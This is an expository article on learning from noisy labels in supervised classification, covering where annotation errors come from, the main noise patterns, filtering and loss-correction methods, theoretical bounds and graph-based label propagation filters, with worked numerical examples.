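# Learning from Wrong Labels: When Discarding or Correcting Suspect Annotations Helps

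## Wrong labels and how a learner can suspect them

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning in which a model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photo, with a label, such as "cat". During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. It should then predict well on inputs outside the training examples. Spam filters and programs that sort satellite images by land cover work this way.

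The loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and the label is "cat", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, whether or not their labels are correct. If someone labels a photo of a cat "dog", training pushes the model towards "dog" as it would for any other photo with that label. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

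### Where wrong labels come from

Most labels come from people, who err in different ways. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a model from survey statistics to split an annotator's error into parts due to the item, the person and the moment. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" would trouble any annotator, because the grammar allows a talking cage. An annotator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and fractures every time it comes up. A tired annotator may accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject the same claim an hour later. The distinction matters because a model can learn a lasting bias as a pattern, whereas momentary slips are scattered across the labels.

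Instructions also cause errors. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, quotes one practitioner who objected to 140-page guidelines and another whose guidelines never settled which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) suggests that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, the cause is probably the guidelines rather than careless annotators, and gives a dataset with 23.7% wrong labels as an example. Other errors are clerical. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites estimates that around 5% of entries in real databases contain encoding errors.

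Many labels are never seen by a careful annotator. Developers scrape photos from the web and take each label from the surrounding page, copying any errors there. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.4% of the labels are wrong in Food-101N, a set of food photos gathered this way. Errors can also arise when software does part of the labelling. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) describes outdoor images that a program cut into regions before a person named each region; where sky showed through leaves, some of the sky was labelled as foliage. Attackers can also plant wrong labels to make a model fail.

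### Three patterns of noise

Researchers sort label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. In symmetric noise, the simplest pattern, every wrong class is equally likely, whatever the example. With K classes and a noise rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to any particular wrong class with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a photo of a cat has an 80% chance of keeping its correct label and about a 2.2% chance of being labeled "truck", the same as its chance of being labeled "dog".

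Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, annotators might label 30% of cats as dogs but almost never mislabel a truck. A table of probabilities with one row for each true class and one column for each observed label describes the noise completely. A blurred photo of a cat is therefore as likely to be mislabeled as a clear one.

Instance-dependent noise lacks that restriction, so the chance of an error can differ between two photos of the same class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a dog in a photo that loses contrast. The fur, snout and ears fade until only a silhouette remains, which an annotator could easily mistake for a black cat, a risk that is absent when the dog is well lit.

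The pattern of label errors matters as well as their rate. A horse labelled "truck" is easy to catch, but a dimly lit dog labelled "cat" looks plausible to both people and models. In a test with 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues caught 97% of the labels they had changed to a random species but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one. Islam and colleagues found that Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on noise from degraded images in ways they did not with a similar amount of noise from unreliable raters. Results with symmetric noise are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles human mistakes.

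### Mistaken, hard and ambiguous examples

When a model's prediction differs from a label, the label may be wrong. The example may also be hard, meaning that the label is correct but the model gets it wrong, perhaps because the object is partly hidden or unlike the rest of its class. Or the example may be ambiguous, meaning that careful annotators disagree about it and no single label is simply correct. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of an animal photo that people might reasonably label either cat or dog. A soft label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, would record the disagreement, but the usual practice is to keep only the majority's answer.

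All of these cases produce the same signal, a prediction that differs from the label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured their proportions in practice. The study used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Other researchers had since re-annotated these images by drawing a box around each noticeable object. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the images and kept the 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Among those where the new annotation clearly showed whether the original label was right, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so the classifiers may have named something that was there. Only 11% were simply hard, meaning that the photo showed one object and had a correct label, but no classifier named a class present in it.

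When classifiers disagree with a label, that is a strong hint that the label is wrong. But even when 66 classifiers all disagree with a label, it is right about two times in five, and adding more models of the same kind will not solve this problem.

### The basic filter

The simplest way to act on the hint is to train a model, use it to predict the label of every training example, and flag as suspect each label that differs from the prediction. One can then remove the flagged example, relabel it with the model's prediction or a fresh human answer, or down-weight it so that it counts for less in the average loss.

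A model that trains long enough memorises its wrong labels, so its predictions no longer contradict them and disagreement stops being a way to find them. Li and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 39.4% of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the true share of wrong ones, but after forty passes it disagreed with only 0.6%.

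The standard remedy is an out-of-sample prediction, which comes from a model that did not train on the example in question. One can split the data into four parts and train four models, each leaving out a different part and then predicting its labels. A method that needs less computation uses predictions from early learning, the first phase of training, when a model picks up what most examples share before it memorises individual wrong labels. Both methods are imperfect because the model doing the checking has itself learned from noisy labels.

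The idea is older than modern neural networks. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, worked with classifiers that store labelled examples and give a new input the label of the closest one. A single stray example can cause errors for the inputs near it. Wilson's procedure compares each stored example with its nearest neighbours among the others (he recommended three) and deletes the example if its label differs from the majority of theirs. New inputs then get the label of the nearest remaining example. For two overlapping bell-shaped classes, Wilson calculated that with very many examples the error would be about 10% higher than the lowest that any rule could reach.

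Wilson's analysis assumes that every label is correct. The deleted examples carry their true class but lie on the side of the boundary where the other class is more common. Deleting them helped because the final classifier handled them badly, so better accuracy after filtering does not by itself prove that the removed labels were wrong.

Brodley and Friedl turned the procedure into a general filter for mislabelled data. They trained three different algorithms (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier) and collected out-of-sample predictions by splitting the data into four parts as above. Their majority filter removes an example when more than half of the algorithms' predictions differ from its label, while their consensus filter requires all three to differ.

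The trade-off between the majority and consensus filters follows from simple probability. Suppose each of the three algorithms wrongly contradicts a correct label 20% of the time, and the algorithms err independently. The majority filter discards a correct label when at least two algorithms contradict it, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The consensus filter discards it only when all three do, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose each algorithm also has a 20% chance of agreeing with a wrong label. The majority filter misses about 10% of wrong labels, while the consensus filter misses 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, because it keeps any label that even one algorithm agrees with. Real algorithms do not err independently, since they all get the same hard examples wrong, so the consensus filter protects correct labels much less than this calculation suggests.

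### Counting what a filter gets right

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 photos, 2,000 have wrong labels, so the noise rate is 20%. A filter flags 2,000 photos, and 1,600 of those have wrong labels.

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged, which is also 1,600 of 2,000. The two are equal because the filter flags exactly as many photos as there are wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors at this setting so that none gains an advantage by flagging more or fewer examples. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, the share of examples flagged equals the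 noise rate times recall divided by precision. A filter with 50% precision and 50% recall would also flag 20% of these photos, so we can't tell from the number of flags whether a filter flagged the right ones.

Removing the flagged photos leaves 8,000, of which 400 have wrong labels. This lowers the noise rate from 20% to 5% but also discards 400 correctly labelled photos, so whether it helps depends on what the model could have learned from them. If people instead give every flagged photo its correct label, all 10,000 photos remain and 4% have wrong labels. If the model's own predictions replace the flagged labels, each of the 400 correct labels that were flagged becomes a new error, and at least 800 labels, or 8%, are wrong.

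Actual filters can do much worse than this one. Brodley and Friedl corrupted labels in a satellite dataset of land cover, swapping pairs of classes that experts tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. In one setting 435 of 3,063 training labels were corrupted on average:

| Filter | Examples removed | Corrupted among them | Precision | Recall | Noise rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
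| Majority | 895 | 357 | 40% | 82% | 3.6% |
| Consensus | 446 | 253 | 57% | 58% | 6.9% |

These figures count only the planted errors as wrong, so true precision was probably somewhat higher. The majority filter threw out more good labels than bad ones but still gave a better classifier than the consensus filter. A nearest-neighbour model scored 76.5% without filtering, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter, compared with 87.3% when trained on the labels without added noise.

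The results differed on their data about bush fires in Australia, where each example was a day labeled from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe). Before the researchers had corrupted any labels, the majority filter removed all but about 50 of the roughly 970 days with a fire. A decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, roughly the score of a model that always predicts "no fire". Brodley and Friedl suspected that the measurements could not distinguish the grades of severity, or that the grades were too subjective to learn. Either way, the filter raised accuracy by discarding hard or ambiguous examples as if they were mislabeled.

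### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Proofs can establish how much label noise a learner can tolerate without a filter, and under what assumptions its predictions are a fair check on the labels, chiefly that similar examples share a label. They cannot show that a given dataset meets those assumptions. Experiments with planted errors give exact precision and recall because the researchers know which labels they changed, but planted errors tend to be simpler than human ones, so filters also need to be tested on mistakes that annotators really made. Asking people to label the same examples again can separate wrong labels from disputed ones. Measuring how the suspect examples affect a model requires training it with and without them and testing it on trustworthy labels. Filters should be weakest when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, because its predictions will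 then repeat the errors instead of flagging them. Experiments on language models and on systematically wrong supervisors test this case.

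## Theory: how much label noise can be absorbed without discarding anything

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label the same clear photo of a cat, choosing from ten classes, and half of them get it wrong. If their errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 500 of the labels are "cat" and about 56 name each wrong class. A model that fits all the labels as well as it can will still predict "cat", so nobody needs to find the wrong ones. Much of the theory of label noise is about how much noise a model can tolerate in this way.

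### The threshold for symmetric noise

With K classes and symmetric noise at rate r, the correct label is more common than each wrong one as long as

1 − r > r/(K − 1),

which rearranges to r < (K − 1)/K. The threshold is 50% with two classes, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. At the threshold itself all labels are equally common whatever the photo shows, so they contain no information.

The argument extends to ambiguous examples. If a share p of careful annotators would give an example a certain label, the share after symmetric noise is

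q = r/(K − 1) + p × (1 − rK/(K − 1)).

Below the threshold, the factor that multiplies p is positive, so the noise brings the shares closer together without changing their order. With ten classes and 50% noise, a photo whose shares were 60% cat and 40% dog ends up with 32% cat, 23% dog and about 6% for each of the other eight classes.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this ordering to prove that neural networks can reach the Bayes error, the lowest error possible for any classifier, from noisy labels alone. Their proof covers consistent networks, whose predicted probabilities converge to the actual label frequencies as the training set grows. When trained on noisy labels, a consistent network converges to the noisy frequencies. The most frequent noisy label is also the most frequent true one, so the network ends up choosing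 the best class even if the noise rate is unknown. Earlier work had proved consistency for several kinds of network, including some with more parameters than training examples, given a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps.

The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and does not give the number of examples required, though networks trained on ordinary datasets have also performed well until the noise was close to the threshold. The theorem does not cover a network that has memorised its labels. Such a network gives nearly 100% probability to whatever label it saw, even where that label's noisy frequency is 50%, so it has not converged in the sense the proof requires.

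### The price in data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how label noise affects learning from limited data. They assumed two classes and random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability r, below one half. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by searching luggage. The official has a list of candidate rules, one of which is right. If every search gives the correct answer, the official can discard any rule that a search contradicts. With 1,000 candidate rules, 55 searches are enough to be 98% sure that every surviving rule is right about at least 80% of travellers. But if searches sometimes miss the contraband, this method may discard the right rule.

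Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r).

The right rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share r of the labels, which is still less than any other rule. Noise shrinks the gap between the right rule and another rule from the other rule's d to d(1 − 2r).

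The random error in a measured disagreement rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a lead that is 1 − 2r times as large takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. At noise rate r, n examples are therefore about as useful as n(1 − 2r)² clean ones. With 20% noise, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 10,000 × 0.6² = 3,600 clean labels. The equivalent falls to 400 with 40% noise and 100 with 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the same inverse-square dependence for much broader families of rules, including infinite ones.

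This gives a rough estimate of what a filter could gain. The hypothetical filter in the previous section started with 10,000 photos at 20% noise and left 8,000 at 5%. If there were two classes and the remaining errors were random, the filtered photos would be worth 8,000 × 0.9² = 6,480 clean ones, up from 3,600 before filtering. Collecting another 8,000 photos at 20% noise, without filtering, would give the same gain. A real filter would probably gain less, because the errors it misses are not random and the correct labels it discards tend to belong to hard examples.

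The rule can also guide spending on annotation. At 20% noise, a clean label is worth about 2.8 noisy ones, so careful annotation is the better buy only if it costs less than 2.8 times as much per label. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) derives a similar purchasing rule for datasets that mix labels of several qualities.

The learner need not know the noise rate r in advance. The right rule disagrees with a share r of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates r. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete, even for rules that simply require certain yes-or-no features to be present, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their guarantee relies on the errors being random, since an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt can do more damage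 at the same noise rate.

### Correcting the loss for class-dependent noise

If one class loses more labels than the other, noise can change which label is most common for an example. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a positive example gets a negative label, and ρ₋ the probability that a negative example gets a positive one. Suppose ρ₊ is 30% and ρ₋ is 10%. An ambiguous example that 60% of careful annotators would call positive then gets a positive label only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the time. At these rates, the noisy majority is positive only if the true positive share exceeds two thirds. Clear examples keep the correct majority label, but examples with a true share between 50% and 67% get a negative one, and more data will not correct this. Priebe and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work which implies that a consistent classifier that ignores this noise can have up to twice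 the Bayes error.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how to undo the distortion without finding a single wrong label. For a given prediction, let L₊ be its ordinary loss if the label is positive and L₋ its loss if the label is negative. They replace these with

- for a positive label: [(1 − ρ₋)L₊ − ρ₊L₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a negative label: [(1 − ρ₊)L₋ − ρ₋L₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

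A truly positive example is labeled positive with probability 1 − ρ₊ and negative with probability ρ₊. In the average over these two cases, the L₋ terms have the factors −(1 − ρ₊)ρ₊ and +ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), so they cancel. L₊ has the factor (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which equals 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ and cancels the denominator, leaving L₊, the loss with the correct label. The same calculation works for a negative example, so the average corrected loss on noisy data equals the average ordinary loss on clean data.

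For example, suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 90%. Its ordinary loss is about 0.11 for a positive label and 2.30 for a negative one. At the noise rates above, the corrected losses are about −0.99 and 2.67. A truly positive example is labeled positive 70% of the time and negative 30% of the time, so its corrected loss averages 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss for a positive label. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected loss can be negative, unlike the ordinary loss. The wide gap between the two corrected values also makes the average less reliable on a small dataset. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the term for limited data grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). When both rates equal r, this factor is 1/(1 − 2r), in line with the squared rule.

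The correction requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be less than 1. It also requires knowing both rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as the bottleneck in practice. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates each rate from the noisy data. An unmistakably negative example gets a positive label with probability ρ₋, and every other example gets one at least as often, so the smallest predicted probability of a positive label estimates ρ₋. But this works only if the data contain such clear cases. If even the clearest negative example had a 5% chance of truly being positive, the estimate in our example would be 13% instead of 10%.

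Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler remedy, which weights errors on positive labels differently from errors on negative ones. With the rates above, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 move the cutoff back from two thirds to one half. This method requires choosing one number, which they did in their experiments by trying several values on held-out data.

### Why noisy labels cannot always reveal the true ones

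*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalises the corrected loss to noise rates that differ between examples. Using it requires the rates for each example, which the noisy data alone may not determine. Suppose annotators label every dark photo of a dog "cat". The dataset is then the same as one in which those animals are cats and every label is correct. Without an assumption connecting dark photos to well-lit ones, no method can tell which is the case.

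Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, made this precise with an example that involves only moderate noise. They consider three kinds of input, a, b and c. Inputs of kind a are always positive and those of kind c always negative, while b is ambiguous. Here are two possible situations, using one setting of their formulas:

| | True share of positives at b | Noise at b | Positive labels observed at b |
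|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 62.5% | 20% of positives become negative | 50% |
| Second situation | 37.5% | 20% of negatives become positive | 50% |

The best prediction for b is "positive" in the first situation and "negative" in the second, but the observed labels are the same in both, so no number of additional labels would help. The clear examples at a and c do not help either, because the noise rates there need not match the rates at b. They would help under class-dependent noise.

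Im and Grigas used this construction to derive a lower bound on the error of every method that uses only noisy labels. Let ρ be the largest sum that the two flip rates can reach at any example. In the worst case, a method's error exceeds the Bayes error by at least ρ/16, however much data it has. They also proved that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. They conclude that ordinary training is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is 48. When ρ is 40%, the upper bound is 120%, which is uninformative because excess error cannot exceed 100%.

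Some instance-dependent noise is harmless. Im and Grigas cite an earlier proof that if both classes have the same flip rate at each example, the best classifier stays the same even when the rate varies across examples. The rate must be below one half at every example, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give a case with two inputs, both truly positive, that make up 10% and 90% of the data and have noise rates of 60% and 48%. The average noise rate is 49.2%, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that wrongly classifies the rarer input as negative disagrees with only 47.2%.

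### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, obtained much tighter limits, for any number of classes, by measuring the noise at each example. Their measure, relative signal strength, compares the most likely class's lead over each other class before and after the noise. Suppose an example certainly belongs to class 2, and its noisy labels are 30% class 1, 60% class 2 and 10% class 3. The lead over class 1 falls from 100 points to 30, a ratio of 0.3, and the lead over class 3 falls from 100 to 50, a ratio of 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smallest ratio, 0.3. If the noise makes a wrong class the most likely label, the strength is zero. Under symmetric noise at rate r with K classes, it is 1 − rK/(K − 1) at every example, which for two classes is Angluin and Laird's 1 − 2r.

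Now suppose the strength exceeds some value κ at all but a share ε of examples. Zhu and colleagues proved two bounds on the average excess error over the Bayes error, where n is the number of training examples:

- For the hardest problem of this kind, every method has an excess error of at least ε(K − 1)/K plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).
- For any problem of this kind, ordinary training has an excess error of at most ε plus a term proportional to √V/(κ√n), apart from logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is.

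With ten classes and ε at 4%, the part that does not shrink with more data is 3.6% in the lower bound and 4% in the guarantee, so a better method could improve on the guarantee only slightly. The other terms depend on the data only through nκ², which extends the squared rule to more classes. For example, with ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, κ is about 0.78, so 10,000 noisy labels are about as useful as 6,000 clean ones.

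The lower bound comes from examples whose noisy label is always class 1 while the true class could be any of the K. These labels carry no information about the true class, so any guess is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time on average. For the upper bound, on examples where the strength exceeds κ, the true lead of the best class over any other class is at most the noisy lead divided by κ. A wrong choice therefore lowers accuracy on true labels by at most 1/κ times as much as it lowers accuracy on noisy ones, so a model that predicts noisy labels almost as well as possible must also predict true labels well. The proof assumes the worst case on the remaining examples, which adds at most ε to the bound.

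Ordinary training here means choosing, from a fixed family of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels. The proof assumes that the family includes the best possible predictor of those labels.

Zhu and colleagues also determined which noise leaves the best prediction unchanged for every example. If every example has one certain true label, the noise can depend on the example, as long as the true label remains more common there than each alternative. If examples can be ambiguous in any way, only errors that fall evenly on all the wrong classes are safe, although their rate may vary between examples.

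### Experiments with pretrained features

The upper bound gives no useful guarantee for a large network that can memorise its labels, because V is too large relative to n. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a network trained beforehand, without the noisy labels, to turn each photo into a list of numbers called features. They then fitted logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the features and the noisy labels as if every label were correct.

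On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, they used features from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. Accuracy was 99.3% with clean labels, 99.1% with half the labels wrong and 95.5% with 80% wrong, then fell to 10.1% at the 90% threshold. A linear classifier that worked directly on pixels dropped only from 41.4% to 39.4% when half the labels were wrong, so the robustness came from using a simple classifier, and the DINOv2 features made it accurate.

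Human labeling errors were a harder test. The CIFAR-N datasets contain the same photos, labeled by people. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, about 40% of the labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes. The table compares test accuracy with that of DivideMix and ProMix, which try to separate clean labels from noisy ones during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
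| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier, features from a network trained on ImageNet | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| Linear classifier, features from a network trained on unlabelled CIFAR photos | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| ProMix | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 71.1% |

With DINOv2 features, the classifier that ignored noise beat ProMix by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N. With the weaker features, it lost to both methods on both datasets. The advantage therefore came largely from DINOv2, and we can't tell from this comparison how well ProMix would do with the same features. Zhu and colleagues compared several training methods on DINOv2 features. A loss designed to tolerate noise raised accuracy on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels from 95.7% to 96.7%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100N from 83.2% to 82.0%.

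Human labeling errors still lowered the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.7 points on CIFAR-100, from 99.3% and 92.9% with clean labels. The CIFAR-10 loss fits the theory. Zhu and colleagues compared the predictions of classifiers trained on clean and on noisy labels, and estimated that the noise changes the best prediction for at most 4% of CIFAR-10 photos, even though it changes 40% of the labels.

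Training the features on noisy labels could be much worse. With a smaller version of DINOv2, further training of the whole network raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% when the labels were clean, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisiest human labels. The pattern of errors also mattered. With half the labels wrong, the simple classifier on DINOv2 features scored 99.1% under symmetric noise but only 74.7% under artificial instance-dependent noise. With 30% of labels wrong, it scored 98.2% under the instance-dependent noise.

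### Room for methods that know more

Priebe and colleagues conjectured that, for noise in general, methods that use the noisy data, for instance to estimate the pattern of the noise, will outperform methods that ignore those data. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues also does not rule out that methods that estimate the noise can beat ordinary training, because it concerns the hardest problem among all those with a given ε and κ, and a method can do better on a narrower set of problems. If the noise is class-dependent and the rates are known, the corrected loss reaches the right answer in cases where ordinary training never does.

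A few clean labels can also resolve ambiguities that noisy labels cannot. In Im and Grigas's example, the majority among 25 clean labels for b would indicate the correct situation about 90% of the time. More generally, Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest listing several possible descriptions of the noise, training a model with the loss corrected for each, and keeping the model that best predicts the labels in a small trusted sample.

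A filter that learns only from the noisy labels has no such advantage. It is part of a learning method, so the lower bound applies to it. If most of the labels for some kind of example are wrong, the filter will tend to predict the wrong labels and flag the correct ones. Filtering can still help a network that would otherwise memorise the wrong labels, since the guarantee for ordinary training does not cover that case. It can also do better than the worst case if the data have structure that the bounds do not assume, such as similar examples usually having the same true label.

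## Theory: the assumption that similar examples share a label

The bounds in the previous section cover even data in which the true label of one photo has no bearing on the label of the next. In most real data, though, similar examples usually share a label. Two nearly identical photos usually show the same animal, so a label that differs from those of similar photos is worth checking. Wilson's 1972 filter relied on this, and so in effect does any filter whose model gives similar inputs similar predictions.

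The most precise statements of this assumption come from semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers in that field need the assumption to fill in missing labels. A filter applies the same reasoning to labels that are present but doubtful.

### Smoothness, clusters and manifolds

*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, distinguishes three assumptions:

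- Smoothness assumption: if two examples lie close together in a dense region of the data, their labels should also be close. For classes, this means the same label.
- Cluster assumption: examples in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class.
- Manifold assumption: data with many dimensions lie roughly on a surface with few.

A region is dense if many examples fall in it. If a chain of closely spaced photos connects a photo of a cat to another photo, each link should preserve the label, so the other photo should also show a cat, even if the two look quite different. The label may change across a gap with few examples. A cluster is a set of examples connected by such chains, so the cluster assumption is a special case of smoothness. A class can have several clusters, but the boundary between two classes should run through sparse regions. Handwritten digits fit this well, because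 a shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which few people write.

Photos of one object taken from every side illustrate the manifold assumption. Each photo has thousands of pixel values, but only the angle changes, so the photos lie along a curve. Distance along that curve measures similarity better than distance between pixel values. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, point out that researchers use the term in two senses. The first is only that the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, such as this curve. They cite a proof that, for numerical prediction, knowing the surface does not by itself speed up learning. The second sense adds that examples close together on the surface have similar label probabilities. This is a weaker requirement than identical labels, and the difference matters when annotators disagree.

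### Predicting a label from its neighbours

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty turned the smoothness assumption into a calculation in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003). Each example is a point in a graph, and each pair of points i and j has a similarity weight wᵢⱼ. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the examples and σ is a distance the user chooses. The weight is 0.61 for two examples a distance σ apart and 0.01 for two examples 3σ apart.

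Let fᵢ be 1 if example i has the label "cat" and 0 if it has the label "dog". Unlabelled examples can take any value in between. The penalty for a set of values is

E = Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the sum counts each pair once. A difference between similar examples costs a lot, and a difference between dissimilar ones costs almost nothing.

To minimise the penalty, hold the labelled examples fixed and vary fᵢ for one unlabelled example. Only the pairs that include i change, so the derivative of E is 2Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Setting it to zero gives

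fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

Each unlabelled example therefore gets the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Because E is a sum of squares, these values minimise it, and they are the only ones that do if a chain of links connects every unlabelled example to a labelled one. If a particle starts at example i and repeatedly moves to a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to the link's weight, fᵢ is also the probability that the first labelled example it reaches is a cat.

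Suppose five photos have the following weights, with zero for every other pair:

| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Photos 1 and 2 are labeled "cat", photo 5 is labeled "dog", and photos 3 and 4 are unlabeled. The averages are f₃ = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1f₄)/1.7 and f₄ = 0.1f₃/0.9, which give f₃ = 0.95 and f₄ = 0.11. Photo 3 is probably a cat and photo 4 a dog, so the boundary falls on the weak link between them. If each photo must be labeled either cat or dog, this labeling has a penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.8 for calling both photos cats and 1.6 for calling both dogs.

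Label propagation methods spread labels through a graph like this, often by repeatedly averaging over neighbours until the values settle. Manifold regularisation adds the same penalty to the loss of an ordinary classifier, which can then also handle inputs outside the graph.

### Hiding a label to test it

Now suppose an annotator has labelled photo 3 "dog". Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty assumed that the given labels were correct and held them fixed, so their basic method would keep the error. To test the label, we can hide it and predict it from the other photos. This is the same calculation as above, which gave "cat" 95%, so we flag the label.

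Photo 3's wrong label also distorts the predictions for its neighbours. Suppose we hide photo 1's correct label instead. Its two neighbours, photo 2 (labelled "cat") and photo 3 (labelled "dog"), have equal weights, so the prediction is 50%, and a strict filter might flag photo 1 as well. The filter in *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (Afonso and Berton, 2020) removes one label at a time, starting with the most strongly contradicted, and recalculates after each removal. In our example, removing photo 3's label raises the prediction for photo 1 to 97% "cat". The filter should then stop, because photo 5 now has the only "dog" label. Hiding it makes every prediction "cat", so the next step would delete a correct label.

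In Afonso and Berton's version, a label's influence weakens with each step through the graph, and each prediction is a weighted sum of the given labels. To predict an example without using its own label, they set that label's weight to zero, which avoids training a new model for every example. They tested the filter with 150 labels, 30 of them wrong, on three image datasets. At 80% precision, its recall was 88.5% on artificial images of the digit 1 and 72.3% on handwritten digits. Recall was only 48.5% on photos of objects, which form more clusters with few labels in each.

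Another experiment used 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, 1,040 of them labelled, and some labels were replaced with random wrong ones. The table compares the accuracy of a label propagation method with and without the filter.

| Labels that are wrong | Unlabelled recordings, no filter | Unlabelled recordings, filter | Labelled recordings, no filter | Labelled recordings, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
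| 20% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 60.2% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 40.0% | 78.5% |

The filter repaired most of the wrong labels but barely improved predictions for other recordings until the noise was heavy. Afonso and Berton think that propagation already worked well because there were many labels and the errors were spread evenly over well-separated classes. These are best-case figures because Afonso and Berton told the filter how many labels were wrong. They warn that overestimating this number could do more harm than underestimating it.

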